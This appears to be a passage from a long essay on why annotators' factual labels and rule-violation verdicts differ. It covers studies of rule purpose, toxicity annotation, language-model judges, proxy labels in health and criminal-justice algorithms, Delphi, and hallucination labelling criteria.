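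These experiments show that a rule question can get a different answer from a factual one even when nobody doubts the facts, but they don't predict leniency for dogs and meals. The dog photographs offered no excuse like a faulty speedometer or a misprinted manual, and without a specific excuse nearly everyone in the chess experiment reported the violation. Applying the meal code didn't mean accusing anybody either, since the code classed a meal as "unfit to be served". If reluctance to blame were the main cause, the gap should have been larger for clothing and comments, where a person had chosen the outfit or written the words, but it was smaller for both.

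This explanation could still account for the small gap for comments if wanting to blame someone can also make people harsher. Turri and Blouw discuss earlier research by the psychologist Mark Alicke, who found that people who want to blame somebody interpret the facts to justify it. An insulting comment may make annotators want to condemn its writer, which would offset any general leniency. The large gaps for meals and dogs would remain unexplained.

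### A rule's wording and its purpose

People also consider what a rule is for. Suppose a host bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest who walks in wearing brand new shoes breaks the rule as worded but doesn't defeat its purpose, while a guest who comes in barefoot with filthy feet does the reverse.

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, ran six experiments with cases like these. In the fourth, 359 people read about rules on shoes, dogs, phones and so on, and said whether somebody had violated them. One group had to answer within 4 seconds, while the other had to wait 15 seconds and briefly explain their answers. The table shows how many said the person violated the rule.

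| What the person went against | After at least 15 seconds | Within 4 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the wording nor the purpose | 6% | 7% |
| The purpose only | 26% | 43% |
| The wording only | 67% | 52% |
| Both | 96% | 94% |

The third row shows a large descriptive-normative gap. In the story, the guest is wearing shoes, so almost everyone would presumably answer yes to a factual question, yet a third to a half of participants found no violation. The second row shows the opposite error, because a model that checked only for shoes would find no violation by the guest with filthy feet, whom a sizeable minority would call a violator.

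In this experiment, people given 15 seconds were stricter about breaches of the wording than people given 4 seconds. This also helps to rule out the explanation that extra thought made people more forgiving in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues, where they took longer over the rule task than the factual one.

Flanagan and colleagues also found that people give more weight to a rule's purpose when it is decent than when it is bad, so they do not simply defer to whoever made the rule. In the first experiment, the purpose was either decent, such as road safety, or bad, such as a king's wish to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that a person had violated the rule. Going against a decent purpose raised this rating by about 2 points, while going against a bad one raised it by 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant.

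People were also more likely to say someone had broken a rule if that person had behaved badly in a way the rule didn't cover. One story concerned a ban on dogs in restaurants and a blind customer with a well-behaved guide dog. In some versions the customer was kind to the dog, and in others the customer had put it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. Across four such stories, in which the person broke only the rule's wording, average agreement that they had broken the rule was 2.60 out of 7 for decent people and 4.37 for those who had behaved badly. In another experiment, participants could record their moral disapproval separately. The difference for such cases shrank but did not disappear (4.06 against 4.74), so people weren't just using the rule question to express disapproval.

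Unlike excuse validation, this research predicts leniency for dogs and meals. A large, placid dog breaks the wording of an apartment's pet code but may not cause any of the trouble the code is meant to prevent. Flanagan and colleagues also found that people were more forgiving of such breaches when they could easily guess the rule's purpose. On a scale from 1 (no violation) to 4 (violation), the average rating was about 2.6 when the purpose was obvious and 3.3 when it was obscure. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. The purpose of a school meal code is very obvious, so people should be more lenient about meals that break only its wording.

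The choice of items may also have contributed. Balagopalan and colleagues kept only items that arguably had a forbidden feature, so their collection has many items where people could excuse a breach of the rule's wording, and few that violate only its purpose. A random sample of lunches might include more unhealthy meals that the wording allows, and some people would call those violations.

The annotators who received hints provide some evidence against this explanation. They knew the question was whether meals were wholesome or dogs suited to small spaces, and their factual answers hardly changed. But purpose may affect only answers to the rule question. For example, someone who thinks a calm greyhound would be fine in a flat has no reason to deny that it is large.

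That suggests a way to tell the two remaining explanations apart. If people are cautious about false accusations, they should be lenient about dogs of doubtful size but not about a dog that everyone calls large. If they are thinking about the rule's purpose, they should sometimes forgive an obviously large dog if it looks clean and gentle. The 2023 experiment has separate labels for size, grooming and aggression, so somebody with access to them could check. Both explanations may be partly right, since people may feel worse about a mistaken accusation when the rule's purpose isn't at stake.

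Judges also disagree about how literally to read a rule. Flanagan and colleagues describe the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship. The law required a year of "continuous residence", and in 2019 the High Court held that even a day trip abroad would break it. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel. A dataset recording whether each applicant had left the country would be accurate under both rulings, but some applicants would meet the residence requirement only under the second.

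Most people still give more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found this tendency across 15 field sites, although its strength varied markedly (*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, 2022). Legal experts were more inclined than other people to disregard their own moral view of the act. If thinking about purpose causes much of the gap between factual and rule answers, that gap may be smaller for trained inspectors than for crowd workers.

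### Toxic comments and the wish to remove them

Online moderation offers evidence on a much larger scale, though the questions match less closely. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each participant rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments.

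Participants rated 53% of this material as not toxic, 39% as slightly or moderately toxic and 8% as very or extremely toxic. The share that counts as toxic is therefore 47% if any toxicity is enough, but 8% if only the top two ratings count. If people applied the lower threshold to "Is this comment toxic?" and the higher one to "Does it break the rule against toxic comments?", their answers would differ for 39% of the material, even if they noticed the same things in every comment.

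The survey doesn't show that people answer the two questions differently, because it didn't ask them to apply a platform's rule. It did ask whether they were comfortable seeing each comment on any online platform, but wanting a comment removed is not the same as finding that it breaks a rule. Somebody may want to remove a cruel remark that no rule forbids, or accept that a joke breaks a rule but want it to stay because they think the rule is silly. They may also find a violation but think a warning is enough. Kumar and colleagues point out that content can harm users without being toxic enough to violate a platform's policy.

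The choice of word alone can create a gap between people's factual labels and their judgements about a rule. Before the survey, the researchers asked separate groups what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", and analysed 225 answers. About a tenth of the people asked about "toxic" mentioned posts that were off-topic or not constructive, while nobody asked about "hateful" did. A team that uses "toxic" labels to enforce a rule against hateful posts will flag some posts just for being unhelpful. The team could prevent this error, which is unrelated to leniency, by asking labellers about the word used in the rule.

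With other factors held constant, people who regularly saw others being targeted also had 0.78 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. Kumar and colleagues suggest that they may have become desensitised. Professional moderators see such material all day, so if they flag fewer comments than crowd workers called toxic, desensitisation could explain part of the difference, whether or not asking about rules instead of toxicity also contributes.

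Kumar and colleagues also compared their ratings with a tool that Instagram uses to nudge people before they post a harassing comment. The tool flagged only 27% of the comments that a majority of participants had rated as toxic. This seems to fit the same pattern, in which a system that intervenes is more lenient than people who only describe, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question. Instagram's tool learned from comments its users had reported, which differ in many ways from the survey's material.

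### Whether language models show the same gap

Language models seem to share the human tendency to consider both the wording and the purpose of a rule. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2026; earlier version 2025), Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan tested 13 models on cases like the guest in new shoes. Because a model might have memorised the published human results, they also wrote new stories after the first four models' training data ended. They compared the models with 115 people, who each read either the old stories or the new ones. Wording and purpose affected the models' verdicts on the new stories too. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new stories, and all four models shifted in the same direction.

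In a second experiment with four newer models, the correlation between a model's average verdicts and people's was typically about 0.91. That is high, but correlation measures only whether the model and people put cases in roughly the same order. A model that rated every case one point more harshly than people did would have a correlation of 1, yet it could report far too many violations.

Some models found violations more often than people did in stories where a person broke only the wording of a rule. Claude 3 Opus, when told to reflect for 15 seconds, found a violation in 98% of cases, while people who had to wait 15 seconds found one in 67%. Gemini Pro 1.5 found one in 70%. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so asking one model the same question 20 times is a poor substitute for asking 20 people, particularly when a team wants to know how much people disagree about an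 item.

Nunes and colleagues asked only whether somebody broke the rule. They didn't separately ask models whether the guest was wearing shoes, so their results can't show whether models answer factual and rule questions differently.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that asks models two questions about the same material. Each of its 697 scenarios describes two candidates with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds, such as two people competing for a job interview. In one version the model predicts who is likely to be picked, and in the other it decides who should be. The researchers call these questions descriptive and normative, and they measured how often a model treated the candidates equally under each. Their separation score is the rate of equal treatment on the normative question minus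 the rate on the descriptive one.

The average score ranged from −0.14 for GPT-5.5 to +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet treated the candidates equally in 79% of cases when deciding, so its score implies that it did so in about 24% when predicting. GPT-5.5 usually treated them equally for both questions. The scores depended heavily on wording. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing a single cue such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average by up to 0.46.

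This contrast differs from the one between factual labels and verdicts, although both are described in the same terms. "Who is likely to be picked?" is a question about what other people will do, so a model can predict that an employer will discriminate and also answer, without contradiction, that the employer shouldn't. In the school lunch case, the verdict follows from the fact under the rule, so it is puzzling that people answer the two questions differently. A high separation score is also desirable on this benchmark, whereas a gap between "fried" and "breaks the rule against fried food" is a problem for anyone who uses one answer to predict the other.

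A researcher could easily test this more closely by showing a model each meal photograph in two separate requests, one asking only whether the meal is fried and the other giving the rule and asking whether the meal breaks it. The researcher could then repeat the rule question, once with a severe penalty for the caterer and once with a stated purpose that the meal doesn't defeat, to see which of the two human explanations, if either, also applies to the model.

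## Which human judgement a classifier should reproduce

Even a team that knows why people answer a factual question and a rule question differently must still decide which answer its classifier should give. Balagopalan and colleagues counted every disagreement between a model and people who had read the code as the model's mistake. They reason that automated decision systems are meant to reproduce people's judgements, so the verdict of somebody who knows the rule is "arguably" the correct label. If a different label is correct, they counted some of the model's correct answers as mistakes.

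### Verdict, text and outcome

A school that bans fried food could want its classifier to match any of three targets: the verdict people reach when they have the rule in front of them, what the rule literally requires, or the outcome the rule is meant to achieve, such as children eating less fat.

Twelve of 20 people called the breaded chicken fried, and 9 of another 20 called it a violation. Suppose the kitchen's records show that the cook fried it briefly and finished it in the oven. Suppose also that a laboratory finds 11 grams of fat in it, and that the school's dietitian wants main dishes to contain less than 20 grams.

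| Target | Evidence | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | 9 of 20 people who read the rule say the chicken breaks it | No violation |
| Text | The rule bans fried food, and the cook fried the chicken | Violation |
| Outcome | The fat content is below the dietitian's limit | No violation |

A model trained on factual labels would output "violation", which is correct on the text but wrong on the verdict and the outcome. If the laboratory had found 25 grams of fat, the same output would be wrong only on the verdict.

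The choice of target can also change a model's overall accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 lunches are fried. People applying the rule fail 45 of those 60 and none of the others. Thirty lunches contain too much fat, and 20 of these are fried. A model that flags exactly the 60 fried lunches is 100% accurate on the text, 85% accurate on the verdict and 50% accurate on the outcome.

The rule's text is the easiest target to defend to a caterer, but it gives a definite answer only where its terms are precise. Unless the code states a weight, no record can settle whether a dog is "large", so somebody has to decide, and the classifier's target becomes that person's verdict. Factual labels are also only people's guesses about what the text covers. The 2023 experiment compared two groups of annotators with each other and did not check either group against kitchen records or the dogs' weights. If people tend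 to overestimate the sugar in a photographed meal, the group that knew the rule may have been more accurate as well as more lenient.

Outcomes matter most when a school is deciding whether to keep its rule, but they are a poor basis for enforcing it. If the rule bans only fried food, a caterer who served none could fairly object to failing an inspection over the fat in its meals.

In favour of verdicts, Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many institutions don't establish the facts before applying the rule. Juries usually report only "guilty" or "not guilty". US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons, and officials often refuse a tax deduction without giving reasons unless somebody challenges the decision. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which order is right. In the tax example, a person who challenges the refusal can make the official justify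 it. A school that uses a classifier to copy people's verdicts but offers no appeal leaves out this part of the procedure.

### The case against copying verdicts

People's verdicts can be inconsistent, as the research on hiring suggested, or prejudiced. Averaging 20 people's answers removes much of the inconsistency but preserves any prejudice that most of them share. Flanagan and colleagues' participants, for example, were readier to find a violation when the person had behaved badly in a way the rule didn't cover. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to do the same wherever its data included the irrelevant behaviour.

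Balagopalan and colleagues don't think factual predictions solve this, and point to rearrest, a biased stand-in for reoffending. They recommend improving how people produce the labels, by collecting new judgements in "idealized settings that manage or mitigate bias" rather than copying past decisions. They accept that this costs much more. For a dress code, a team might hide faces, show the same outfit on people of different builds and ask annotators to justify each verdict.

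This is a sensible proposal, but it weakens the claim that the correct label is simply what people decide. A team can't call one setting better than another without a standard for deciding which verdicts are biased. If annotators excuse a large dog because it looks gentle, they may be applying the pet code sensibly or favouring an attractive animal. To tell the difference, the team has to consider the code's wording or its purpose.

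### Health costs in place of health needs

A team that distrusts verdicts may train a classifier to predict the outcome instead. Outcomes are often hard to observe, so developers tend to train on a proxy that somebody already records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helps US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. This one was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs.

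The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared, which raised Black patients' share of this group to 46.5%.

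The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poverty and transport, and to problems in how the health system treats Black patients, including discrimination and a lack of trust. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

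The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
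| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that best identified expensive patients was the worst at identifying ill ones. When the program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

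This error differs from the one in the lunch example, where the label "fried" is the condition stated in the rule. No rule defines a patient's health needs by the cost of their care. The cost figures accurately measure spending, but spending is only correlated with health, and unequal access to care distorts that correlation. Better instructions for annotators wouldn't have solved this problem, because the developers needed to measure something other than cost.

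Copying doctors' decisions wouldn't have removed much of the bias either. Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile and could enrol them in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement, but they give little reason to prefer it as a training target.

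### Rearrest in place of reoffending

Courts and parole boards in the United States use risk assessment tools when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the best known of these tools, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the research that followed treated recorded outcomes such as new arrests as the truth, although many crimes never lead to an arrest.

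Two people might each have a 40% chance of committing one more offence. Police make an arrest for half of such offences where the first person lives and for a quarter where the second lives. Ignoring wrongful arrests, their chances of rearrest are 20% and 10%. A model that estimates these chances perfectly would rate the first person as twice the risk, although both are equally likely to offend again.

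The direction of the bias depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police have more choice about whom to stop. Some researchers therefore use only arrests for violent crime, which they consider a fairer measure. Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. After adjusting for state, they found that White and Black offenders had similar arrest rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, White offenders generally had higher arrest rates, largely because police forces with a greater share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller proportion of cases. A violent-crime tool trained on these arrests could therefore underestimate the risk from some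 Black offenders, while a tool trained on drug arrests could overestimate it.

Developers don't agree on which record should count as reoffending. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning tools that predict reoffending. Seven defined it by convictions, two by arrests, one by charges, and one by anything that returned a person to custody. Counting convictions should include fewer innocent people than counting arrests, because a conviction requires stronger evidence, but it also misses more offences.

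Adding information to a model can make a proxy more harmful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that developers should leave out a feature if, with the model's other features held constant, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. In the paper's example, two people have identical criminal records, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives them a higher score when it includes where people live. But they probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, which is a reason to lower their score.

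Rearrest is a faulty record of the event the court wants to predict, whereas a "fried" label can be correct and still fail to predict the verdict. Better data on crime would reduce the error in a risk score, but even with a perfect forecast, a court would still have to decide how much risk justifies keeping somebody in jail.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report that common models enlarge the racial bias already present in the COMPAS data. They argue that if correcting a model makes it worse at predicting rearrest, this doesn't show that the public is less safe, because rearrest is a biased measure. That seems right, but they also say that reliable data on who commits crimes don't exist, which makes it hard to confirm that a corrected model predicts crime any better.

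### Delphi and the pooling of moral opinions

Delphi, a research system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, copies human verdicts without any written rule. A user describes an everyday situation and the model outputs a moral judgement. It answers "it's okay" to "killing a bear to save a child" and "it's wrong" to "killing a bear to please a child".

Delphi's developers collected almost none of its training data specifically for the model. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the original paper on Delphi, all 1.7 million examples came from existing datasets, and the developers kept the crowd workers' judgements "as is". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.5 million examples came from Social Chemistry, a collection of judgements about everyday behaviour, and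 the rest from three smaller datasets. The developers used templates to turn these into questions and answers, and created extra examples by reversing statements. For instance, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and taught the model to reject it. The 1.7 million examples therefore represent far fewer separate human answers. The developers then trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on these examples.

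Delphi's data include some moral judgements that its developers constructed from existing annotations. About 28,000 examples, less than 2% of the total, came from Social Bias Frames, whose annotators had marked whether social media posts were offensive or lewd, among other things. The developers rewrote each post as an act of saying or posting it and converted the annotations into moral labels, so an annotation that a post was offensive became a judgement that posting it was wrong. They took the wording of the verdicts from a handwritten list.

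On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples. These figures measure agreement with the workers, who were mainly educated, white Americans. Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as "normal", although many people there consider it offensive.

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) objects to the whole task. Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it records people's moral beliefs without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues answer that a survey can do this, but a system that tells a user "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its developers intended.

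They also reject averaging people's views to reach moral answers. Averaging many guesses at the weight of an ox works because the ox has a weight that somebody can check, but moral answers can't be checked that way, and the majority may be prejudiced. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe support. They argue that societies correct such views through debate, whereas nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. The crowd workers can't answer for its verdicts either, because they never judged the new situations it is applied to.

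In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues cite this critique among arguments that moral disagreement makes the project "a fool's errand". They reply that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so a model might learn what people widely agree on. They say that publishing the judgements doesn't mean endorsing them, and that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide for people's decisions.

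Jiang and colleagues also accept that popular opinion needs correcting. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in many people's moral judgements, and later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns. The researchers tried two ways of correcting Delphi. It initially rejected 1.3% of 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, and training it on additional judgements, many about race, gender and other identities, reduced this to 0.7%. They also built a version that combines Delphi's outputs with rules based on ten moral principles, such as not killing and not deceiving. This version was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions from users and 2.0% less accurate on the original kind of data.

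The appeal to consensus answers only part of the objection. Widespread agreement that murder is wrong doesn't help with questions people disagree about, and a widely accepted verdict is still a prescription. The version with explicit principles is a better reply, because a critic can see which principle affected an answer and dispute it. But somebody still has to choose the principles, and Jiang and colleagues say their own choice was only a demonstration.

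Talat and colleagues' objection is weaker against a classifier that enforces a school's meal code, because the school wrote the rule, can change it, and can answer for a wrong decision if it allows appeals. Delphi's users have no such institution to complain to.

### Whose judgement counts

A developer who chooses verdicts as the target must still decide whose verdicts to use. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements about rules to vary between groups and cultures, and suggest that public oversight of these systems should consider whether the annotators are representative.

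*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) tested whether annotators' identity affects their labels. Three groups in the United States labelled the same online comments: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and people who identified as neither. Many of the comments mentioned African American or LGBTQ people, and the annotators' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated the toxicity of those comments. The annotators rated toxicity, not whether a comment broke a platform's rule, so the study doesn't show how much verdicts on a rule would differ.

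When groups disagree, the mix of annotators can decide the label. Suppose 80% of African American annotators and 40% of other annotators call a comment toxic. If African Americans make up 13% of the annotators, the overall share is 0.13 × 80% + 0.87 × 40%, or about 45%, so the majority label is "not toxic". If the developer weights the two groups equally, the share is 60% and the label becomes "toxic". A larger sample wouldn't settle which label is right, because the disagreement is about how much weight each group's judgement deserves.

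Goyal and colleagues argue that the people toxic comments are likely to target are best equipped to label them, since they may recognise insults that others miss or know that a phrase is harmless within their community. This is a good reason to include them as annotators, but the majority view within any one group can still be wrong. Expertise doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with White users.

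A classifier that applies a written rule should usually reproduce the judgement of the people authorised to apply it, such as inspectors or moderators, because they have to justify their decisions and can be overruled. A platform can still ask affected groups to label a sample of comments and look for those on which they disagree with its moderators. If it stores each group's labels separately, it can later change how much weight each group gets without paying for new labels.

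## How closely the training context must match the deployment context

No team can reproduce the deployment context exactly when it collects labels. A school can ask inspectors to judge photographs of its own lunches, but the inspectors will be looking at a screen, with no caterer waiting for the result. If every such difference made the labels unusable, nobody could train a useful classifier. A team therefore needs to know which differences change people's answers, and by how much.

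There are four main kinds of difference, which the food diary and the lunch inspector can illustrate.

| Difference | Food diary | Lunch inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question asked | "Is this meal fried?" | "Does this meal break the rule?" |
| The information shown | The photograph only | The photograph and the kitchen's menu |
| The kind of material | Restaurant dinners and home cooking | Trays from one canteen |
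| Hidden processing | The app brightens and compresses every photograph | The camera sends unedited images |

The earlier formula for the extra error from factual labels covers all four kinds of difference. For each item the model receives in use, it squares the difference between the shares of people who would say yes in the training and deployment contexts, then averages the results. A different question or different information changes the shares. New material changes which items are averaged, and the model may have learned nothing about the new ones. Hidden processing changes the item, so the model receives a different picture than it would have in training.

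### Five screen layouts with one meaning

Annotators' answers depend partly on how the screen presents a question, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) measured this by having 917 annotators in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five screen layouts but gave everyone the same definitions and examples. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

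| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both options on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

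People who saw both options on one screen may have ticked one and moved on, and people who went through the whole set twice may have grown tired. Kern and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

They then trained a set of models on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels from all five, using tweets the models hadn't seen. Models did not do best on labels from their own layout, although they should have if the layouts had to match. On the combined test labels, the hate speech models' balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on hateful tweets and on the rest, ranged only from 68.1% to 70.4%.

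This is good evidence that a team need not match every detail, probably because everyone was applying the same definition of hate speech. The models trained on different layouts also agreed with each other more (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels from those layouts did (0.48 to 0.60). Much of the disagreement between layouts may therefore have been chance variation among three annotators, which training averaged out. The remaining shift was too small to change many verdicts, because moving a score by a few points matters only for tweets near the cutoff.

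But Kern and colleagues used the same definition to label the tweets and to test the model, so their experiment doesn't refute the case for asking labellers the question that the model will answer.

A team can't ignore layout altogether, either. A platform measuring how much hate speech it hosts would get a figure 25% higher with the layout that produced the highest rate than with the one that produced the lowest. That difference of 6.7 percentage points is close to the average descriptive-normative gap for comments, which was below 8 points, so for online comments the page design may matter about as much as whether annotators have seen the rule. The descriptive-normative gap for meals and dogs was more than twice as large.

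### One word with two criteria

Changing what a label means can do far more harm than changing the screen layout. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Researchers who build hallucination detectors often start with a dataset of quiz questions and short reference answers. They have a language model answer the questions, then use software to label each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the reference.

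*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for labelling an answer a hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. Suppose the question is who painted the *Mona Lisa*, the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci", and a model answers that Leonardo painted it and that it hangs in the Louvre. The answer is true, but the reference doesn't mention the Louvre, so the answer is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

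One person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person, who labelled 300 of them, agreed strongly with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The first person found hallucinations in 401 answers and none in the other 499. Seven language models then judged the same answers, once with instructions based on faithfulness and once with instructions based on correctness. The table gives the combined errors of four of these models.

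| Judge | Good answers wrongly flagged, faithfulness instructions | Good answers wrongly flagged, correctness instructions | Hallucinations missed, faithfulness instructions | Hallucinations missed, correctness instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

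With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the good answers. A benchmark that used these labels to measure factual correctness would mostly penalise detectors for accepting true details.

The correctness instructions were also more detailed, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a detailed version of the faithfulness instructions and a terse version of the correctness ones, and tested both with GPT-5-mini. The extra detail made no detectable difference under either criterion, but switching from faithfulness to correctness improved agreement with the human labels at both levels of detail.

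A capable judge doesn't necessarily infer the intended criterion. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 interpreted the faithfulness instructions very differently, and Valjakka and colleagues couldn't explain why. With better instructions, the small Llama model stopped flagging good answers but missed many more hallucinations.

Neither criterion suits every purpose. Someone checking a summary against a document wants faithfulness, because a summary shouldn't add facts, even true ones. It is a mistake to collect labels under one criterion and score them against the other, but this is easy to do by accident when the labels are in a column headed "hallucination".

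### What the Civil Comments raters could see

Even when annotators answer the right question, their labels can be wrong for a later use if they lacked information that the later user has. For example, crowd workers rated the toxicity of comments in Civil Comments, the archive of news-site comments from which Balagopalan and colleagues drew their material, without seeing the comment each one replied to, whereas a moderator can usually see both.

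Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, describe how judging a comment without its context can mislead. "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own, but not after somebody has asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Context can also make a comment look worse. Of the raters who saw only a comment calling someone a "tattle tale", 36.6% called it toxic, compared with 80% of those who also saw the previous comment.

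The researchers had new raters label 10,000 of the comments with the previous comment shown. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. These figures partly reflect differences between the two sets of raters. The new raters worked through another site, which had selected them for accuracy, and the number of raters per comment differed. A larger group is more likely to give at least one toxic vote to a comment that few people mind.

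The yes-or-no labels are less sensitive to a single vote, and 94.7% of them didn't change, but most of these comments were harmless with or without context. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), a later analysis of nearly all the same comments, found that the original raters called 7.2% of them toxic and the raters with context only 1.2%. (The two papers presumably handle tied votes differently, since a six-point fall requires at least 6% of the labels to change, and the first paper's figure is 5.3%.) A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would flag six times as many of these comments as the raters who had seen the conversation.

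An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Toxicity Detection* (2020), doesn't confirm the direction of this effect. Separate groups labelled 250 comments with and without context, and the majority label changed for 13. With context, nine became toxic and four stopped being toxic, a split that chance could easily produce. Annotators may also ignore relevant context even when they are shown it. In preliminary tests, workers tended to ignore the context when it included more of the earlier comments, and the researchers had to add a question about the previous comment to make people read it.

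Average test results can hide this kind of mismatch. Xenos and colleagues added the previous comment to the text an existing classifier scored. The classifier's error over all 10,000 comments hardly changed, because most of them didn't depend on context, but it fell on comments where context had moved the human score by at least 20 points. A team that wants to know whether missing information matters should therefore test the doubtful items separately.

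### How Perspective API spread context-free labels

The classifier in that test was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. Xenos and colleagues, who included staff from Google and Jigsaw, explain that Perspective's training labels came from annotators who hadn't seen the previous comment. Jigsaw also based a public competition on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, and other developers trained their own toxicity classifiers on data from Jigsaw's competitions.

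Perspective API was free and fast, and Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it in their comment systems. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it. They set aside 18 critiques and sorted the rest by how they used the service.

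| Use of Perspective | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| As a system to evaluate or compare with others | 83 |
| To measure the toxicity of online discussion | 50 |
| To remove toxic text from the data used to train language models | 29 |
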